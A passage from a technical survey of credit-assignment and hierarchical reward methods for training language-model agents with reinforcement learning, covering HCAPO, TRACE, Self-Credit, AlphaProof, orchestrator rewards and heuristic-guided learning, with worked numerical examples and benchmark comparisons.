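Using $\bar h$ as the denominator changes what the ratio measures. Tan and colleagues justify the substitution by noting that an action's ordinary probability is the average of its hindsight probability over all possible outcomes, but $\bar h$ is an average over the different actions in one attempt. If two routine actions have hindsight probabilities of 0.9 and the census search has 0.3, the average is 0.7 and the ratios are 1.29, 1.29 and 0.43, so the search that mattered most gets the least credit. HCAPO may therefore mostly reward actions that look obvious in hindsight, which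 could still be useful if wasted actions tend to look odd. Attempts on WebShop, a simulated online shop, did get shorter, taking about 5.8 steps under HCAPO compared with 7.8 under GRPO.

HCAPO also depends on the model being able to explain an outcome, and Tan and colleagues warn that small models may do this poorly. Their results show little sign of that problem, since the gain over GRPO on ALFWorld was 14.2 points for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 13.8 points for one with 7 billion.

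### Measuring progress toward a known answer

The developer usually knows the right answer to each training question. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use it to check after every call whether the agent has got any closer. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the attempt up to that point, and the method computes the probability it gives to the right answer. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the logarithm of that probability after $k$ calls, averaged over the answer's tokens. The remaining gap and the credit for the next call are

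$$d_k = -\bar\ell_k + \epsilon, \qquad \delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$. A call that halves the gap earns $\log 2 = 0.69$, and a call that changes nothing earns 0.

Suppose the right answer to the Baltic question is a single token with a starting probability of 0.01. The agent first makes a useless search for rainfall, then finds the electricity data, then the population data. The table shows the credit for each call under the formula and under two variants. One variant is the plain change in log-probability, which Tao and colleagues tested as an alternative. The other is the three-call average they used in training.

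| Call | Probability afterwards | Plain log change | TRACE, one call | TRACE, three-call average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall search | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Electricity table | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Population table | 0.50 | 1.61 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The plain log change gives the most credit to the electricity table, while TRACE's formula gives more to the population table because that table closes a larger share of the remaining gap. In single training runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 32.4% with plain log changes and to 35.5% with TRACE's formula.

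The one-call credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, which depends only on the first and last states, as in potential-based reward shaping, so an agent can't get a higher total by adding unnecessary calls. The three-call average doesn't have this protection. It combines a call's credit with the credits of the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, so that a search gets some credit when the page it found turns out to be useful. But it also gives the rainfall search 0.51 just because two good calls follow it. Looking ahead helped overall, but with Tao and colleagues' longest window, accuracy fell to 28.9%, below GRPO.

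The final advantage combines this credit, $c_k$, with the ordinary one:

$$A_{i,k} = A_i + 0.2\,\big(c_k + \text{a share of } A_i \text{ for the last three calls}\big)$$

If the agent then gives the wrong answer and $A_i$ is −0.58, the three calls get −0.59, −0.55 and −0.54, close to the −0.58 each would get under GRPO. If every attempt in the group fails, $A_i$ is 0 and the calls get +0.10, +0.17 and +0.22, whereas GRPO would provide no learning signal. Tao and colleagues also describe a test in which accuracy peaked at a weight of 3, not 0.2. The two weights may be on different scales, so the true balance between the two terms is unclear.

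In their published examples, the credits often do single out the call that mattered. One agent made four unproductive calls in a row before a reworded search returned the former name of a software company, and that search earned 5.44 of the attempt's total of 6.62. In a failed attempt, the agent looked for the surname "Bush" on an incomplete page, found no match, and wrongly concluded that none of three women had that name. That call got −4.05. (Some of the published credits are too large for the formula with $\epsilon = 0.1$, and are probably plain log changes.)

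The frozen model's probability for the right answer can also rise just because a page mentions that answer, even if nothing on the page shows that it is right. On the Baltic question, a list of the nine countries could raise the probability of the right one from 0.01 to 0.11 and receive more credit than the electricity table, although the list contains no information about electricity.

### Checking the agent's own citations

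Yin and colleagues' method, Self-Credit, asks the agent which calls mattered. When its text reaches 16,384 tokens, the agent writes a summary to replace the history and cites the calls it found decisive, usually two to five. It does the same at the end of the attempt. The agent could get around this by citing everything, so the method checks its citations against the other attempts in the group. Two searches match if at least 60% of all the documents they returned are the same, and two page views match if they opened the same document. The ordinary advantage is then multiplied by a weight, $A_{i,t} = w_{i,t} A_i$:

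| Attempts that cited a matching call | Weight in a success | Weight in a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more successes, no failures | 2.5 | – |
| One success, no failures | 1.5 | – |
| Successes and failures | 1 | 1 |
| One failure, no successes | – | 1 |
| Two or more failures, no successes | – | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| None | 1 | 1 |

Suppose two of 16 attempts succeed. GRPO gives every call in the successes +2.65 and every call in the failures −0.38. Self-Credit gives +6.61 to a search cited in both successes and no failures. Early in training, it gives −0.57 to a search cited in five failures and no successes. This penalty assumes that a call cited only in failures is probably bad, which is risky on hard tasks because several failed attempts may cite the same useful first search, while the two successes happened to find the evidence another way.

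The agent's citations were better than chance but far from reliable. Yin and colleagues compared them with the searches that had returned a document containing the answer. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken citations, was 59.7, compared with 43.1 for citing every call. When they replaced the agent's citations with random ones, final accuracy fell from 47.0% to 38.6%, close to the 36.9% reached by a method that used summaries but did not credit individual calls.

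The penalty for repeated failures mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 34.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 40.6% to 26.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model learned to search excessively and failed to commit to an answer. Extra credit for cited calls can therefore encourage pointless activity, as the bonus for opening sources can.

### Reward models that score single calls

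Another option is to train a separate model to score each call. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, answer questions with a search tool. They then had it review each finished attempt and label whether each call was necessary and whether it was well executed. A call scored 1 only if it was both. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 labelled attempts to predict these scores.

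During training with GRPO, they compare the first calls of all attempts with one another, then the second calls, and so on. The score $\tilde s_i^{\,k}$ for call $k$ of attempt $i$ becomes

$$\hat s_i^{\,k} = \frac{\tilde s_i^{\,k} - \text{mean}(\tilde s^{\,k})}{\text{std}(\tilde s^{\,k})}$$

The advantage of a call is the ordinary advantage plus 0.01 times the discounted sum of $\hat s$ for that call and later ones. When Ma and colleagues instead compared all the calls in a group together, the agent learned to avoid penalties by making fewer calls, which is another form of tool avoidance. If later calls tend to score lower than earlier ones, pooling penalizes an extra call on average, even when it is as good as other calls at that stage. Comparing calls by position removes this average penalty, and it also raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5%.

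On seven sets of factual questions, the scores raised average accuracy under GRPO from 42.3% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter agent and from 46.9% to 48.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. On mathematics with a code tool, the gains were 2.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.5 points at 7 billion. The gains were modest but consistent, and the tasks were short, with at most five searches or three code runs each. Both marks were useful, because rewarding only well-executed calls led the agent to make too many calls and gave the lowest accuracy. Accuracy also suffered when the reward covered only necessary calls, though the agent made fewer of them.

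Scoring individual steps doesn't help with credit assignment if the method then adds the scores together. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, had an agent write a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment added 0.1 to the reward and a negative one subtracted 0.1, but GRPO used only the total. With a 4-billion-parameter model, writing the assessments raised success on ALFWorld from 86.7% to 91.4%, and adding the reward raised it to 96.9%. Because an agent could learn to praise itself, they introduced this reward partway through training and phased it out before the end.

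### How the methods compare

With their published settings, these methods rarely turn GRPO's punishment of good calls in failed attempts into a reward, although that punishment is the usual argument for using them. GiGPO and HCAPO give a failed attempt a return of 0 at every step, so their adjustments in failed attempts can't be positive. Self-Credit never uses a weight below 1 in a failure. Ma and colleagues' scores can be positive, but they have a weight of 0.01, so a call's own score, if 1.5 standard deviations above average, only raises its advantage from −0.58 to about −0.57. TRACE can do more, but a call would need a credit of about 2.9 to cancel −0.58. The gains therefore probably come mostly from dividing credit better in successful attempts, punishing some mistakes more than others and, with TRACE, learning something when every attempt fails.

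The table gives the main results in percent. BrowseComp-Plus consists of hard questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. The TRACE rows average the scores on BrowseComp-Plus, GAIA and two other sets of web-search questions.

| New method | Benchmark | Model | GRPO | GiGPO | New method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
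| HCAPO | WebShop | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| TRACE | Four search benchmarks | Qwen3, 4 billion | 29.5 | 26.5 | 34.0 |
| TRACE | Four search benchmarks | Qwen3, 30 billion | 32.5 | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3, 8 billion | 27.7 | 26.1 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3, 32 billion | 33.3 | 38.2 | 47.0 |
| Self-Credit | GAIA, text only | Gemma4-E4B | 34.3 | 13.3 | 39.2 |

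GiGPO did very well on the household game and the shop, where states repeat, but scored below GRPO in four of the five search comparisons. On GAIA it lost 21 points. The 8-billion-parameter model that Yin and colleagues trained with GiGPO made fewer calls than the one trained with GRPO and never opened a document that contained the answer. These results fit the worry about repeated states, but the two groups who reran GiGPO on search tasks were testing methods of their own and may have tuned GiGPO less carefully than those methods.

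HCAPO's small lead over GiGPO is weak evidence that it works better. Their ALFWorld scores differ by 0.6 points, while HCAPO's varied by ±2.3 across three runs. HCAPO improved more clearly, to 96.9%, with an optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring actions. Tan and colleagues used GiGPO's settings but copied the scores of the other methods from earlier papers. On seven sets of search questions, they report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO averaged 48.3%, compared with 47.2% for GiGPO. But the seven scores they list for HCAPO average 47.3%, only 0.1 points above GiGPO.

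Self-Credit's large gains over GRPO come partly from its summaries, which let the agent work for longer. The 32-billion-parameter model took 39 turns per question, compared with 13 under GRPO. Self-Credit beat the method with summaries but no credit for individual calls by 10.1 points at 32 billion parameters and 8.5 at 8 billion. The BrowseComp-Plus test had only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's 5.6-point lead over its closest competitor at 32 billion parameters amounts to fewer than five questions, although Yin and colleagues averaged three runs.

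The BrowseComp-Plus scores of TRACE and Self-Credit can't be compared directly because Yin and colleagues trained on 747 of the benchmark's own questions, while Tao and colleagues trained on synthetic ones. Their results for plain GRPO also differ. Tao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.0%, higher than the 27.7% of Yin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model. None of these papers tests HCAPO, TRACE and Self-Credit against one another, and every comparison in the table comes from the developers of one of the methods. These comparisons are decent evidence that credit for individual calls can improve on GRPO, but they don't establish which method is best.

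### When nobody knows the right answer

TRACE can't work without a known answer. Tao and colleagues also doubt that it would work for long answers, such as a code change that affects several files. Many different changes might be correct, so a useful call could make the agent's own solution more likely without making the developer's reference solution easier to predict.

GiGPO, HCAPO and Self-Credit need only a score for the result, not the answer itself. If the agent writes a market report and a judge model scores it, these methods can still divide that score among the calls, but any errors in the score will affect the credit each call gets. If the judge gives long reports higher scores, the calls that made the report longer will get the credit. HCAPO also needs a final state that clearly counts as a success. If it puts a mediocre report into the prompt, the model can estimate which searches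 would lead to that report, but not which would have led to a better one. Self-Credit needs to separate successes from failures, and with graded scores the dividing line would be the group's average. In a group of poor reports, the calls behind the least bad ones would then get extra credit.

A reward model for single calls can score a search without knowing the final answer, and a method called DRACO assigns credit to steps using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a judge model. But whether a call was necessary still depends on what the finished work should contain. Ma and colleagues' judge scored searches for questions with short factual answers, where a useful search usually finds a missing fact. For a market report, the judge would have to recognise that a search that finds nothing may be valuable because it rules out a competitor.

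## Dividing the task into subgoals and separate policies

A designer can divide a task into parts before the attempt, each with its own goal and check, instead of dividing the final reward afterward. The parts can also have separate policies, such as a planner that assigns work and searchers that carry it out.

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a single mistake fails the task, it needs an average of about 169 attempts, or up to 16,900 steps, to complete a hundred-step task once. If the task is instead divided into ten subgoals of ten steps each, and a program checks each subgoal before the agent moves on, each try at a subgoal succeeds about 60% of the time. The agent then needs about 1.7 tries per subgoal and about 167 steps for the whole task. Training also gets better feedback, because about 85% of groups of four attempts at a subgoal contain both a success and a failure,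 compared with about 2% of groups of four attempts at the whole task.

The designer gets these savings only if they can tell when a subgoal is complete and if the completed subgoals add up to the whole task. On the Baltic question, an agent could find a table of electricity use and a table of populations and still fail because one of them starts in 2005. Formal mathematics meets both conditions and provides the best-understood examples.

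### Options and MAXQ

Researchers were dividing tasks this way long before language models. *MIRA* (2026), a paper on agents with memory, traces the idea to the options framework that Sutton and colleagues introduced in 1999. An option is a high-level action defined by the states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping. For example, "find the population figures" could be an option that starts whenever the search engine is available and stops when the agent has a table. A higher-level policy then has to make only three or four choices to answer the Baltic question.

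A related method, MAXQ, arranges subtasks in a hierarchy and splits the value of each choice in two, as *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* explains:

$$Q(i,s,j) = V(j,s) + C(i,s,j)$$

$V(j,s)$ is the reward the agent expects to earn while it carries out subtask $j$. The completion function, $C(i,s,j)$, is the reward it expects from then until it finishes the parent task $i$. With a penalty of 1 per call, if a population search takes three calls and the agent then needs five more to finish the parent task, the search has a value of −3 − 5 = −8.

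The best policy for a subtask can be a poor one for the whole task. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) illustrates this with the choice of an exit. Suppose the nearer exit is 3 steps away but leaves 20 steps to the destination, while the other is 6 steps away and leaves 8. An agent that has learned "reach an exit" as a separate subtask takes the nearer one and walks 23 steps instead of 14. Its solution is recursively optimal, meaning each policy is the best one given the policies of the subtasks below it. The 14-step route is hierarchically optimal, the best that the hierarchy allows. Even that may not be the best route overall, because the agent can't take a shortcut, such as one through a courtyard, if the designer didn't include it in any subtask.

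MAXQ is designed to achieve only recursive optimality. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, this lets the agent solve each subtask without reference to its context. If recursive optimality isn't enough, a designer can include the relevant context, such as the destination, in the subtask. The same remedy applies to a language model that searches for population figures for another agent. If it doesn't know what the figures are for, it may return the first table it finds, even if the country names don't match those in the electricity table.

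### AlphaProof and the longest branch

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how AlphaProof learned to prove theorems with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Each action is a tactic, a short command that changes the current goal. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns what remains to be proved. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, and an attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the attempt reaches its compute limit.

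Some tactics split a goal into several. To prove "P and Q", for example, the agent can prove P and Q separately, and Lean guarantees that the two proofs together prove the original statement. For a state with several subgoals $g_1, g_2, \dots$, the return is the lowest of their returns:

$$G(s) = \min_i G(g_i)$$

If the subgoals take 3, 7 and 4 tactics, the return is −7. Adding the subgoals' returns, which Hubert and colleagues call the more natural choice, would give −14.

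The minimum corresponds to elapsed time when the parts run in parallel, and the sum corresponds to the total bill. Suppose three agents work on parts of the Baltic question at the same time, making 3, 7 and 4 calls that take a minute each. All the parts are ready after 7 minutes, but the user pays for 14 calls.

The two rules can also favour different ways of splitting a problem. A split into three subgoals of 7 tactics each has a minimum of −7 and a sum of −21. A split into subgoals of 1, 2 and 9 tactics has a minimum of −9 and a sum of −12, so the minimum favours the first split and the sum favours the second. Hubert and colleagues chose the minimum because it encourages the agent to create subgoals of balanced difficulty. This makes sense for a search, because long proofs are disproportionately hard to find. With ten plausible tactics at every step, there are a billion sequences of nine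 tactics but only ten million of seven. The minimum makes less sense for an agent penalised for every call, since adding two more 7-call subtasks to an existing one would not change the minimum.

AlphaProof looks for proofs with an AND-OR search. At an ordinary state, the search needs only one tactic that works (OR), but after a split it has to prove every subgoal (AND). A neural network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and predicts the return. The search converts a prediction of $k$ remaining steps into $\gamma^{k-1}$, which is the discounted goal reward in Koenig's thesis. With $\gamma = 0.9$, subgoals of 3, 7 and 4 tactics score 0.81, 0.53 and 0.73. After a split, the search gives priority to the lowest score, so it tends to work on the seven-tactic subgoal first. If that subgoal turns out to be impossible, the search has wasted little effort on the easier ones.

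The −1 penalty for each step never applies to failed attempts here, because training discards them. The network learns from successful proofs, imitating their tactics and predicting how many steps remain, so the penalty only distinguishes short proofs from long ones. The agent also can't save steps by submitting a wrong answer, because Lean would reject it.

### What AlphaProof needed and achieved

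Before reinforcement learning, AlphaProof's network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and then on 300,000 tactics from human proofs. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems into 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each. AlphaProof tried to prove some statements and disprove others, so even a mistranslated problem could be useful practice. The training system prioritized problems that the agent solved sometimes but not always, which are also the problems GRPO can learn from. Reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU days (equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days), and the translations took another 100,000 TPU days.

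The table shows the percentage of test problems that AlphaProof solved with different amounts of compute per problem. The last two rows include further reinforcement learning at test time on hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem.

| Computing per problem | High-school competitions (miniF2F) | Past Olympiads, no geometry | Putnam, a university competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
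| 12 TPU hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the strongest earlier system in their comparison, solved 88.9% of the miniF2F problems and 5.3% of the Putnam ones, although its miniF2F score may come from a different version of the benchmark. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after experts translated them into Lean by hand. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem it solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

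These scores reflect the whole system, so they can't settle whether the minimum is a better rule than the sum.

### Probabilities, step counts and invented subgoals

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal's value as the probability that the system can prove it. When the system splits a goal into subgoals, the goal's value is the product of their probabilities. Subgoals with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 give a value of 0.29, however long their proofs are. The product assumes that the subgoals are independent, which Lample and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If two subgoals depend on the same missing lemma and each has a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.25 but the true value is 0.5.

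The system proved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 36.6% for GPT-f, the previous best. On a set of theorems in Metamath, another formal language, it proved 65.4% after training only on human proofs and 82.6% after also training on its own searches. The 82.6% figure counts theorems solved at any point during training on those same theorems, so it measures how well the system can work through a fixed list of problems.

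Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues, in *QEDCartographer*, also multiply values, but their values count steps. A goal that needs $k$ more tactics has a value of $\gamma^k$, so subgoals of 3, 7 and 4 tactics give

$$\gamma^3 \cdot \gamma^7 \cdot \gamma^4 = \gamma^{14}$$

This is the sum rule in another form. For a tactic $a$ that turns goal $s$ into a set of subgoals $f(s,a)$, the training target is

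$$V(s) = \max_a\ \gamma \prod_{s' \in f(s,a)} V(s')$$

A tactic that finishes a goal leaves no subgoals, and an empty product equals 1, so the finished goal gets a value of $\gamma$ without an explicit reward. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues wanted to avoid bonuses like TacticZero's for creating and solving subgoals. They point out that an agent rewarded for simplifying goals could keep applying a tactic that replaces the goal with "False", which is very simple but usually impossible to prove. With their formula, an unnecessary subgoal can't raise the value, because no value is greater than 1.

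QEDCartographer proved 2,445 theorems in a large set of software and mathematics projects with a limit of 512 search steps. Proverbot9001, an earlier tool, proved 2,259 with the same limit and 2,400 without it. On theorems that both tools proved, QEDCartographer's proofs were 26% shorter on average. The better estimate of remaining steps seems to have improved the search's efficiency more than it expanded the range of theorems the tool could prove.

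In both of these systems, the subgoals come from splitting the current goal. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Bourbaki*, let a language model invent its own by stating lemmas and trying to prove them first. The reward at each step is

$$R(s_t, \text{theorem}) + \lambda R(s_t, \text{current subgoal})$$

where $R$ is 1 for a solved goal and 0 otherwise. Lean can check every lemma, but it can't check whether the lemma helps. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and no discounting, eleven trivial lemmas would earn more than the theorem. Bourbaki is less exposed to this problem than a trained agent would be, because it uses the reward only to guide a search with existing models, and a run counts as a success only if it proves the theorem.

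Bourbaki solved 26 of 658 Putnam problems using two models together. The fairest test of the method uses only one of them, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 7 billion parameters. With 128 samples per problem, that model solved 15 problems without Bourbaki and 23 with it. With another model, Bourbaki solved only one more problem at each of two sample sizes.

### Learning from the solved parts of failed proofs

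AlphaProof discards failed attempts, but Lample and colleagues use the goals solved in them to train their value model. The model learns that every solved goal was provable, even if the main theorem remains unproved, while their policy learns only from complete proofs. QEDCartographer trains on the subgoals of human proofs as separate tasks, so it can get credit for solving a subgoal without proving the whole theorem.

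*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) applies a similar idea to GRPO. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets one reward, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get another. The method subtracts the group's success rate from these rewards and adds the result to the ordinary advantage, but only on the first token of each tactic. Suppose one of four proofs succeeds and a tactic before the first error in a failed proof earns 0.5. The advantage on that tactic's first token is then −0.58 + (0.5 − 0.25) = −0.33, a smaller penalty than the −0.58 it would get under plain GRPO.

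Lean checks only that each step is valid, so a tactic it accepts may not help complete the proof. With 64 attempts per problem, Kim and Yun's training raised one model's miniF2F score from 56.7% to 59.2% and a second model's from 57.2% to 57.8%. On ProofNet, another set of theorems, the first model stayed at about 19% and the second rose from 17.7% to 18.5%.

### Orchestrators and sub-agents

ArCHer (2024), an early hierarchical method for language-model agents, trained a single agent at two levels. A value function estimated the worth of whole turns, and these estimates served as the reward for training the agent's choice of tokens within each turn.

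Many recent systems give the levels to separate agents. An orchestrator divides the question into subtasks and sends them to sub-agents, which work in separate contexts and return reports. *AOrchestra* (2026) treats each delegation as a tool call, and its objective is again success, optionally minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The designer then has to decide how to count the cost of sub-agents that work at the same time. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) measures this with critical steps, the number of steps on the longest path through the work:

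$$N_{\text{critical}} = N_{\text{main}} + \sum_g \max_i N_{g,i}$$

$N_{\text{main}}$ counts the orchestrator's own steps, and $N_{g,i}$ counts the calls by sub-agent $i$ in parallel batch $g$. If the orchestrator takes 5 steps and its three parallel sub-agents make 3, 7 and 4 calls, there are 19 steps in total but 12 critical steps, because only the longest sub-agent run counts. Taking this maximum is equivalent to AlphaProof's minimum with the sign reversed, since steps are to be minimized.

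*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduces an orchestrator of this kind, called Agent Swarm. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, gives its reward as

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first term rewards the result, the second rewards working in parallel, and the third rewards sub-agents that finish. Prompting Guide, a website on language models, explains that the second term keeps the orchestrator from falling back on sequential work. The third discourages it from starting many sub-agents that do no meaningful work. The weights on the second and third terms gradually fall to zero during training, so the final policy optimises only the result. Under GRPO, however, the size of these weights would cancel out in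 groups where every attempt has the same result, as the size of a flat penalty per call does. The extra terms would therefore keep their influence in those groups until the weights reached zero.

According to Kimi, Agent Swarm needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent to reach the same performance when searching for many items at once. It also reduced running time by 80% in internal tests. These are the company's own figures, and the survey notes that Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the method. Fewer critical steps don't necessarily mean a lower cost. In the example, ten more sub-agents with 7 calls each would add 70 calls without increasing the 12 critical steps.

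Running many sub-agents at once doesn't guarantee speed either. When *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at the same time on average, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. A reward for parallel work should therefore depend on the time saved, not on the number of sub-agents.

Other designs reward the quality of the plan. *E³-Orch* (2026) rewards performance, low cost and "completeness", meaning that the plan is well formed and executable. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) adds rewards for correct formatting, varied and parallel tool use, and efficiency. A plan can meet all of these conditions and still be wrong. For example, the orchestrator can check that a request for population figures is executable without detecting that it specifies the wrong years.

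*COLLATOR* (2026) gives a bonus for using few tokens. A correct answer gets the full bonus, while a wrong answer with a valid plan gets the bonus multiplied by $\rho < 1$. Suppose the bonus falls linearly from 1 at 2,000 tokens to 0 at 10,000, and $\rho$ is 0.2. A correct answer that used 4,000 tokens gets 0.75, and a wrong answer with a valid plan that used 2,000 gets 0.2. But when every attempt in a group fails, the bonus favours the one that used the fewest tokens, which is how tool avoidance starts. Setting $\rho$ to 0 would remove the bonus for failures.

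### When a sub-agent succeeds and the answer is wrong

Suppose three sub-agents each independently do their part correctly 80% of the time, and the answer is right only if all three do. The system succeeds 51% of the time. When it fails, any given sub-agent has done its part correctly 59% of the time. If all three share the final reward, most of the punishment therefore goes to sub-agents that made no mistake.

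Kimi K2.5 and E³-Orch avoid this by training only the orchestrator and leaving the sub-agents' weights unchanged. According to Prompting Guide, Kimi K2.5 uses this approach because a correct answer doesn't mean that every sub-agent performed well, and because training everything together on a noisy, sparse reward can be unstable. The drawback is that the sub-agents never improve. If they are bad at finding population figures, the orchestrator can only learn to give them clearer instructions or ask them less often.

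*From Delegation to Coordination* trains both the orchestrator and the sub-agents, and divides the group's advantage among the sub-agents according to how much their reports contributed. Critical steps don't enter the reward, and all credit still comes from the final answer. This protects against rewarding sub-agents for completing easy but irrelevant subtasks, but a good report can go unrewarded if the orchestrator ignores it.

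COLLATOR tests the orchestrator's decisions more directly. It compares two plans that differ in exactly one field and credits that field with the difference in reward. If a plan earns 1 with one choice and 0 with another, the choice probably mattered. But language models give different outputs from run to run, so the difference between a single pair of runs could be due to chance.

### Finding milestones without a proof checker

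Web tasks have no equivalent of Lean's subgoals, so a person or a system has to choose the milestones. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) observes that web agents often repeat unproductive actions or fail to identify the next milestone, and it argues for feedback at each milestone.

*MileGPO* (2026) infers subgoals from the agent's own attempts. It links the attempts into a graph of states, looks for states associated with success, and gives more credit to those with stronger evidence of that association. This needs no human labels or separate reward model. But a state can be associated with success without marking real progress, as the paper points out. If both successful attempts at the Baltic question opened an encyclopedia page about Estonia first, that page would look like a milestone even if it hadn't helped. MileGPO therefore adds a step to separate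 real progress from coincidence.

Chen and colleagues raise a concern that applies to any such method. Researchers may use the same assumptions about what counts as progress to train an agent and to evaluate it. If a milestone is wrong, an agent that learned to reach it would then also score well on the evaluation.

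## Starting from a heuristic policy

If a policy succeeds on 1% of attempts, only 7.7% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success, because $1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.077$. At a 10% success rate, 57% of groups do. A sparse reward therefore needs a policy that already succeeds sometimes. This is why Vasan and colleagues counted how often their untrained policies reached the goal, and why AlphaProof's network imitated human proofs before it learned from its own.

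Designers who lack such a policy often have a heuristic that does the job fairly well without further training, such as a script, an older model or a file of solved examples. For the Baltic question, a script could search for the two tables, divide one by the other and report the highest growth rate. It would fail whenever the tables spelled a country's name differently, but it would probably still beat an agent that succeeds 1% of the time.

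### Letting the heuristic take the first steps

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) lets a heuristic, called the guide, act for the first $h$ steps of each attempt, and then the learner takes over. At first $h$ covers the whole attempt. It shrinks each time the results pass a threshold, until the learner does everything itself.

Suppose a task takes five steps and an untrained learner gets each one right 40% of the time, so it completes the task 1% of the time. If a reliable guide takes the first four steps, the learner succeeds 40% of the time. Once training has raised its success on the last step to 90%, the guide can take only the first three, and the learner succeeds 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the time. By the time the learner has to do all five steps, it already gets each of the last four right 90% of the time, so it succeeds 0.4 × 0.9⁴ = 26% of the time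 instead of 1%.

Uchendu and colleagues prove that a guide can spare simple exploration methods the exponential search that Q-learning faced with a goal reward. The experience needed then grows only polynomially with the horizon, provided that the guide visits the states that the best policy visits. At every step and for every state $s$, the condition is

$$\frac{d^{*}(s)}{d^{g}(s)} \le C$$

where $d^*(s)$ and $d^g(s)$ are the probabilities that the best policy and the guide are in that state. If the best policy always opens a certain database and the guide opens it in one attempt out of 50, $C$ is at least 50. The guide doesn't have to act well once it gets there. But if it never opens the database, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

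In simulations of a robot arm, the guide helped most when data were scarce. With 20 demonstrations for training the guide, Uchendu and colleagues' method learned to pick up any object with a success rate of 91%, compared with 33% for the best alternative. With 20,000 demonstrations, their method reached 95% and the best alternative 93%. Choosing $h$ at random for each attempt eventually worked about as well as shrinking it gradually, so most of the benefit seems to come from starting in good states rather than from the order in which the learner sees them.

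A language model can take over partway by continuing a solution that already has a good beginning. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, developed this into a method called PrefixRL. They chose 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-weight Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They cut each solution at three random points, between 40% and 80% of the way through, and trained the model both to continue from the resulting 3,000 openings and to solve the 1,000 original problems. Training updated the weights only on what the model wrote itself, so the model never had to imitate the openings.

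The trained model's accuracy on the original problems, without any opening, was 45 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternative, which imitated the same solutions before reinforcement learning. It was also about twice as efficient, even counting the compute used to find the solutions. Surprisingly, a model trained only with openings also got better at problems without them, though this took longer when all the openings were long.

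The experiments covered mathematics without tools. For a research agent, the harness could paste the recorded searches and their results into the context and let the agent continue. If the recorded attempt had changed files or placed an order, the harness would also have to recreate those file changes or that order.

### Using the heuristic to estimate value

A heuristic can also estimate how much reward is still to come from a state. Potential-based shaping can use such an estimate without changing which policy is best, but the agent still has to learn how an action affects a reward a hundred steps later. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon as well. If $\hat V(s)$ is the heuristic's estimate for state $s$, the reward and discount factor become

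$$\tilde r = r + (1-\kappa)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s')\big], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \kappa\gamma$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 1$, this is the original task. With $\kappa = 0$, the agent considers only the immediate reward and the estimate for the next state. A discount factor of 0.99 makes rewards matter for roughly $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ steps ahead, and $\kappa = 0.9$ reduces that to about nine.

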